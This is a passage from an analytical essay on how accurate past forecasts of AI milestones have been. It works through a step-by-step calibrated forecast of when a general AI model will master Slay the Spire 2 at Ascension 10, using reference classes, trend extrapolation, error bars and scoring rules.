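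One way to correct for this is to count each event once, using the median ratio of its forecasts. This barely changes either figure: the overall median is still 1.0, and the spread is a factor of 2.9 instead of 2.8. But 12 events are still a small sample, and the same laboratories and hardware advances affected several of them.

Fame also affects which forecasts survive to be counted. Eleven of the finished forecasts come from groups or lists that preserve both successes and failures: the 1982 championship, the 1989 poll, the 2016 survey, and Brundage's and Cotra's lists. Their typical miss is a factor of 1.4, compared with 2.4 for the other 16, which people mostly quote individually. The difference suggests that famous quotations exaggerate forecasters' errors. It would probably shrink if the 11 open forecasts could be scored, because they all come from lists, polls or crowds.

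Successful forecasts can also gain from fame. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* gave Kurzweil's chess date as 1998 and cited it as a reason to take his later predictions very seriously. Ross Dawson's *Ray Kurzweil* also lists the forecast as a success, but the passage it quotes says only "before the end of the century". Using 2000 instead of 1998 would change Kurzweil's ratio from 0.9 to 0.7.

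### Forecasts of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of AI forecasts in general, analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI from a database that the Singularity Institute, an AI research organization, had assembled. It reduced each prediction to one date, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two suspicions about AI forecasts, which Grace, as quoted by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, also lists among common complaints. One is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data don't support this idea, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of the expected death.

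The other suspicion is that forecasters always predict AI is about twenty years away. This had more support, since 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) gave a wait of 16 to 25 years. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Alexander describes a version called Platt's Law, in which the wait is thirty years. Such a date is close enough to interest listeners, but the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check it.

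Expert dates in Armstrong and Sotala's data often differed by fifty years, so many of them must be badly wrong, but nobody could tell which ones were right. The data don't support their broader conclusion that experts showed no sign of adding value, because experts and non-experts can have the same range of answers even if one group's answers are more accurate.

The study also explains why game milestones might be easier to forecast than human-level AI. Experts tend to do well when a task is repeated, can be broken into parts, and gives quick feedback. Forecasts of human-level AI offer almost none of this, whereas chess programmers met at tournaments every year and saw new ratings. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress through steady work from progress that needs a new insight, whose timing is much harder to predict. Faster chess hardware came mostly from steady work, and Levy's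 and Kurzweil's extrapolations did well. Go needed new ideas, and most forecasts gave dates that were much too late.

### How exaggerated is the history of AI hype?

Muehlhauser gives reasons to distrust the collection of human-level AI forecasts. He examined 65 predictions that contractors had gathered for the same institute. Forty-six came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A search that started with machine learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

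He found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. But in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, so he may not have meant human-level AI. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

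Most computer scientists of the period seem not to have shared the famous optimists' timelines. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42% expected them to take more than fifty.

Muehlhauser also quotes two early forecasts that included a range. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good expected a really useful artificial brain in twenty years "multiplied or divided by" one and a half, if anyone built one within a century. By 1977 McCarthy, who had once predicted that a chess program would beat Levy within ten years, said that AI would need conceptual breakthroughs and might take "five to 500 years".

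Good's factor of 1.5 was far too narrow for the finished game forecasts, where it would have covered only 12 of the 27 ratios. A factor of ten, which McCarthy allowed either side of fifty years, would have covered 26, but a range that wide would give little guidance.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a much newer set of predictions, from the website AI Digest's survey about AI progress during 2025. The 421 participants forecast scores on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI) and the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Many also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

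These forecasts were of values at a fixed date, but estimating when each series reached its forecast value gives an approximate error ratio. The estimates assume that benchmark scores rose steadily and that revenue grew at a steady percentage rate.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Implied error ratio | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 | 87% |
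| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.3 | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 77% |
| Revenue | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.6 | 58% |

All six ratios lie between 0.6 and 1.3, a much smaller spread than in the game forecasts. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly the share expected of calibrated forecasts. The short horizon and the existing scores probably helped. AI companies were also trying to improve on several of these tests, whereas a game may attract no interest.

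Even so, the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Fewer than half of the participants gave usable ranges, and each person's errors probably affected several of their answers. Some forecasters had also seen, before answering, that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score to about 24%.

The participants were unusually confident about rapid AI progress, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Yet on most of these measures, their median forecast was too low. They underestimated revenue most, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Many also seem to have extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, when revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. Even from the correct starting figure, the growth they extrapolated would have produced at most $19.2 billion.

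## Building a calibrated date forecast, with a worked example

A forecaster can use past errors to put a realistic range around a new date. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the wording.
2. Choose two or three reference classes.
3. Extend the performance trend.
4. Ask whether anyone is trying.
5. Combine the estimates into one median wait.
6. Widen the forecast to match past errors.
7. Reserve some probability for "never, or never tested".

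In this example, the milestone is reached when a general model with a generic harness matches a top human who has had 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2. The milestone was still open on 5 December 2026.

### Fixing the wording

Cotra's version of this milestone doesn't name a difficulty setting or a win rate. A forecaster could fill the gaps like this:

- The model wins at least 80 of 100 consecutive runs at Ascension 10, the top level of standard play, divided as evenly as possible among the characters.
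- It plays from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. It may keep notes, but may not look up guides, use a solver or replay a fight.
- It gets 50 practice runs first, and its developer has not trained it specifically on the game.
- Someone publishes the result with recordings of the runs.

The 80% is a judgement, because no one seems to have measured top players' win rate after 50 hours of practice. With unlimited practice, they win about 95% of runs.

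The criteria count practice in runs because people and models play at different speeds. In Baalorlord's *Ironclad victory!*, a winning run at Ascension 10 took one hour, so 50 hours is about 50 full runs. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (Chen and Xie, 2026), GPT-6 Astra took a median of 13.7 seconds per decision. A run with one of the characters takes about 800 decisions, according to Chen and colleagues, so Astra would need about three hours for it and would finish only about 16 such runs in 50 hours.

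"Ascension 10" is a clearer criterion than "the hardest setting", because a recent version of the game added a Dread mode with further handicaps. The game is still unfinished, so the criteria also need a rule for later changes. For example, Manifold's market on an easier Slay the Spire 2 milestone requires a valid run to include beating the fourth act if the developer adds one. The ban on replaying fights is useful because, in the first game, a player could quit during a fight, restart it and get the same random outcomes, so she would know which cards were coming.

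Cotra's ban on guides in the training data worked for a one-year forecast. Over several years, the ban becomes almost impossible to satisfy, because new models will probably have been trained on a lot of text about a popular game. A ban on looking things up during play is easier to check. It also sets a harder test than Epoch AI's SpireClimb, which, according to Chen and Xie, gives models access to the game's wiki.

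Even with 100 runs, a model can pass by luck. A model with a true win rate of 75% would win 80 or more about 15% of the time. If five such models took the test, there would be a 56% chance that at least one passed. A stricter question could require a second set of 100 runs.

### Choosing reference classes

One natural reference class is games that general models have recently learned to play. Claude finished Pokémon Red 15 months after its first public attempt. The best models took six months to go from struggling with the first Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its easiest setting.

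Progress was as fast on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar games. R&D World reported that every leading model, including GPT-5.4 from March 2026, scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. By September, Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. It scored 99.9% with software OpenAI designed to preserve the model's reasoning between calls, and 62.7% in the standard harness.

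The median of these three waits is about six months. But none of the three milestones required expert play, and the list leaves out games that models still haven't mastered, such as Minecraft. Doubling the median to one year is a rough allowance for both. The continuous version of Laplace's rule gives a similar answer, because it sets the median further wait equal to the time already passed without a success, which is nine months since Slay the Spire 2 came out.

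A second reference class is the eight game milestones in the 2016 expert survey. Like this milestone, they had strict conditions, and many weren't a priority for any large laboratory. On the generous count, researchers reached four of them, after 3, 3.5, 3.7 and 6.4 years, and the other four were still open after 10.5 years. That makes four successes in a combined 58.6 years of waiting, or a hazard rate of about 7% a year and a median wait of ten years. On the strict count of two successes, the median wait is 25 years.

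The two classes therefore differ by at least a factor of ten, and no later step is likely to change the answer that much. The survey class is useful because it includes failures. Its weakness is that programs were far from most of its milestones in 2016, while general models already win some runs at Ascension 10.

### Extending the trend

The *log-odds* of winning are better to extrapolate than the win rate, which can't rise in a straight line for long because it stops at 100%. For a win rate p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Elo ratings use the same idea on a different scale. A win rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.4, and 20% has −1.4.

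The trend should come from the hardest setting, because results at easier ones can be misleading. Chen and Xie trained programs specifically for Slay the Spire 2, and these won 80% of runs at the lowest difficulty but only 8% at Ascension 10.

For general models, the longest record comes from the first game. Mantell and Stewart report that the best model won 20% of runs at the game's hardest setting in October 2026. Six months earlier, models had struggled even at the easiest setting. If we therefore assume a 2% win rate at the hardest setting then, the log-odds of winning rose by 2.5 in half a year, from −3.9 to −1.4, which is a rate of 5 a year.

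Astra's 35% in the sequel has log-odds of −0.6. Reaching 80% would require a rise of 2.0, which would take about five months. But Astra had the wiki in that test, and other results are much worse. Chen and Xie gave it 11 runs at Ascension 10 through a text interface, and it won none. If its true win rate were 35%, it would lose all 11 less than 1% of the time. It also won none of eight runs with one character, the Defect, in a setting similar to SpireClimb. This second result is weaker evidence because Chen and Xie didn't record the screenshots or the random seeds, which determine the cards and enemies in each run, though they noted that outsiders can't check SpireClimb's individual runs either.

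The tests differed in several ways, so it is unclear how much the wiki helped. A forecaster might assume that Astra's win rate without it was 5%, which is consistent with no wins in 11 runs. The remaining gap is then 2.9 + 1.4 = 4.3, and closing it at 5 a year takes about 0.9 years from November 2026, or 0.8 years from early December.

### Farmer and Lafond's error bars

Brundage recommended a method for judging how far to trust a trend like this in the post that contained his 2017 predictions. The method comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), a study of how the costs of 53 technologies, from chemicals to disk drives, fell over time.

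They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by the same average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so a lucky year moves the starting point for every later year. To forecast, they take the latest value and add the average yearly change for each year ahead. If that average comes from n past changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

K² × (n − 1)/(n − 3) × (τ + τ²/n)

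K is the typical size of a shock, estimated from the same data. In the last bracket, τ accounts for new shocks, which accumulate, and τ²/n accounts for error in the estimated average change. The effect of that error grows with each year forecast but shrinks with more data. The fraction (n − 1)/(n − 3) allows for the uncertainty in K itself. The table gives the square root of the result, in units of K.

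| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

Dividing such an error by the yearly rate of progress converts it into years, which gives a range of dates around the forecast. Suppose the forecaster who extended the trend in chess ratings in 1990 had data on 16 yearly gains, which averaged 50 points with shocks of 40 points. Her typical error seven years ahead would be 136 points, or 2.7 years. If she had data on only five yearly gains, her typical error would be 4.6 years.

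Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts of past costs, each up to 20 years ahead and using only the data available at the time. Errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because a good year tends to follow another good year, so they added a correction. More than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted.

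The price of solar panels, for example, had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years. The corrected method gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. A forecast like this is useful because it includes the possibility that a long trend fails.

The test makes the forecasting method look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which trends will stall.

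Fitting a different curve to the same data doesn't protect much against error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product had been made. The two usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so they shouldn't count as independent estimates.

The formula needs more than three past changes, so it can't be used for Slay the Spire 2, where the trend above has only one, and half of that is assumed. The forecaster has to get her error bars from the record of other game forecasts instead.

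### Is anyone trying?

A trend continues only if people keep working on the problem and testing the results. For Slay the Spire 2, the signs are mixed. No laboratory is known to have made the game a goal, and Notebookcheck, writing about Astra's Portal run, described Anthropic as concentrating on computer use and coding rather than games.

But people outside the laboratories have been testing models on the game since its release. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (ndwang, 2026) describes how, in March 2026, a hobbyist spent $100 and a Friday night streaming Claude's attempts. Epoch AI and two university teams have since published results. General models may also get better at the game without anyone aiming for it, which was not true of Angry Birds programs.

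Specialized programs show what a determined effort can do. Chen and Xie's average was 8%, while Chen and colleagues, publishing within weeks of them, reported at least 62% with every character. Chen and colleagues trained each network in 2 to 11 days, using one graphics card for the learning for most of that time. But the ban on specific training would disqualify a general model trained on the game in the same way.

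The main risk is therefore that nobody runs this exact test. At three hours each, the 150 runs would take 19 days one after another, which is manageable for a research group but difficult for a hobbyist. Testers may also prefer a newer game.

### Combining the estimates

There are now three estimates of the median wait: 1 year from recent games, 10 years from the survey milestones and 0.8 years from the trend. An ordinary average would let the longest dominate. Since the error ratio treats waits as multiples of each other, the *geometric mean* is a better choice. For three equally weighted numbers, it is the cube root of their product:

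(1 × 10 × 0.8)^(1/3) = 2 years

Equal weights are a simple starting point. Dropping the survey milestones would give 0.9 years, and using only the survey milestones would give 10 years. The one-third weight on the survey already allows for the risk that nobody tries, so the forecaster shouldn't add much more for that risk later.

### Widening the range

The next step turns the two-year median into a cumulative forecast:

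P(reached by t) = (1 − q) × Φ((ln(t/m) − μ) / σ)

Here t is the time from now, m is the raw median wait of 2 years, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The parameters μ and σ are the centre and spread of the logarithms of past error ratios, and q is the probability reserved for "never, or never tested".

With μ = 0 and q = 0, the formula gives a 50% probability at two years, so m is also the median date. If σ = 1, the probability reaches 10% after 0.55 years and 90% after 7.2 years, a range from mid-2027 to early 2034.

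These round values closely match the record. The median ratio for the 27 finished forecasts in the pooled table was 1.0, so μ = ln 1 = 0. The spread of the ratios was 0.44 in base-10 logarithms, or 1.01 in natural logarithms (0.44 × 2.3).

Setting q at 10% allows for the possibility that the developer removes Ascension 10 or that testers permanently lose interest. The probability of reaching the milestone is then 22% within one year and 45% within two. The median date moves from December 2028 to March 2029 because the curve now levels off at 90%.

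Including the 11 open forecasts gives μ = ln 1.4 = 0.34 and σ = 1.27. Much of that shift comes from milestones that nobody demonstrated, so combining these values with a reserved share q would count the same risk twice. The table therefore uses q = 0 for the row that includes the open forecasts and q = 10% for the others.

| Version of the forecast | By December 2027 | By December 2028 | By December 2031 | By December 2036 |
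|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished forecasts, m = 2 | 22% | 45% | 74% | 85% |
| All forecasts, m = 2 | 21% | 40% | 68% | 84% |
| Constant hazard rate, m = 2 | 26% | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Finished forecasts, m = 0.9 | 49% | 71% | 86% | 89% |
| Finished forecasts, m = 10 | 1% | 5% | 22% | 45% |

The first three rows are similar. The last two use the same error spread as the first row but change the reference classes, which makes far more difference. Time is therefore better spent improving m than refining σ.

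### When a year passes without a success

Suppose nobody has reached the milestone by December 2027. The main forecast gave a 22% chance of success by then and 45% by the end of the second year, so the chance for that second year is now

(0.45 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) ≈ 30%

The median date moves from March 2029 to February 2030. The probability reserved for "never" also grows from 10% to 13%, because the failure is slightly more likely if the milestone will never be reached. That probability would be 38% after five years without a success.

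With a constant hazard rate and the same q, the chance is 26% in the first year and 25% in the second. The widened curve instead starts low, peaks and then declines, which suits a milestone that programs can't yet reach but are approaching. If they still haven't reached it after many years, the forecaster has good reason to suspect an obstacle or a lack of interest.

At very short horizons, the constant hazard rate is more sensible. Cotra's deadline for her own version of the milestone was 31 December 2026, less than four weeks away. For this question, the widened curve gives less than a 0.1% chance by that date, which is too confident when somebody could already be testing a new model. The constant hazard rate gives about 2%.

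### Do old errors apply at today's pace?

Most of the errors behind σ come from chess and Go, and a sceptic could argue that they are a poor guide to AI in 2026. Recent forecasts give this objection some support. In January, Cotra forecast progress in software engineering for the rest of the year, and within two months she found those forecasts much too conservative (*i underestimated ai capabilities again*, 2026). By August her ten tasks were also running ahead of schedule, although several people whose views she respected had told her in January that she was probably somewhat too bullish (Planned Obsolescence, *hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

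The error ratio doesn't assume any particular pace of progress. If progress is five times as fast as it was in the 1990s, a good forecaster should forecast waits a fifth as long. The old errors are still relevant if forecasters miss these shorter waits by similar factors. In the pooled table, forecasts of five years or less were typically off by a factor of 2.0, slightly more than the longer ones. Farmer and Lafond also found that the fastest-improving technologies had the largest random shocks, so a rapid trend isn't necessarily steady.

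The best evidence against this reply is the AI Digest survey about 2025, whose six error ratios all lay between 0.6 and 1.3, which corresponds to σ = 0.31. With the trend's 0.8 years and no reserved share, that σ would give a 76% chance by December 2027 and a 10%–90% range from June 2027 to February 2028. But it is too narrow here, because most of the survey's forecasts started from published benchmark scores, whereas nobody has yet run the exact test in this question, and even Astra's current win rate is uncertain.

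The objection applies more strongly to m. A third of the weight went to the survey milestones, and most of those still unmet are in games that large laboratories ignored or stopped working on. If general models keep improving at Slay the Spire as a by-product of other work, that comparison is too pessimistic, and the 49% in the row for m = 0.9 is more accurate. The best argument for the lower figure is that the conditions are unusual, so somebody has to choose to test a model without the wiki. A forecaster who finds both arguments equally convincing can average the two curves, which gives 35% by December 2027 and 58% by December 2028.

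### Logging, updating and scoring

Brundage found it "a pain" to track down all his old forecasts, and decided to put future ones in blog posts or mark them with a hashtag. A useful record of a forecast contains the date, the full wording, the three estimates and their weights, the values of m, μ, σ and q, and the resulting probabilities. It should also include a copy of the scores behind the trend, because tests change. For example, after Epoch AI banned a card in its board-game test, it reran only three of the older models under the new rule.

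The forecaster should return to the entry once a year and whenever someone publishes an important result. If nothing relevant has happened, she only needs to rule out the dates that have passed, as in the calculation above. If there is new evidence, she should estimate m again. Suppose a model wins 50% of runs without the wiki in June 2027. Its log-odds are 0, so at 5 a year it would reach 80% in about 0.3 years. With the other two estimates unchanged, the new median wait is

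(1 × 10 × 0.3)^(1/3) ≈ 1.4 years

This wait starts in June 2027, so she shouldn't also remove the months that have already passed. She should also keep and score the old forecast, because a later correction could otherwise hide its mistakes.

You can use a Brier score at each anniversary to score the forecast on whether the milestone has been reached, and the CRPS to score the whole curve once it has. The two main versions of this forecast would score as follows in December 2027.

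| Forecast for December 2027 | Brier score if reached | Brier score if not reached |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (m = 2) | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 49% (m = 0.9) | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The outcome is also some evidence about which reference classes to trust. Someone who gave the two versions equal weight in December 2026 should raise the faster one's weight to 69% if a model succeeds within the year, and lower it to 40% if none does. To learn about her calibration, she needs at least a dozen such entries, preferably about different games, because a single new model could settle several questions about the same game.
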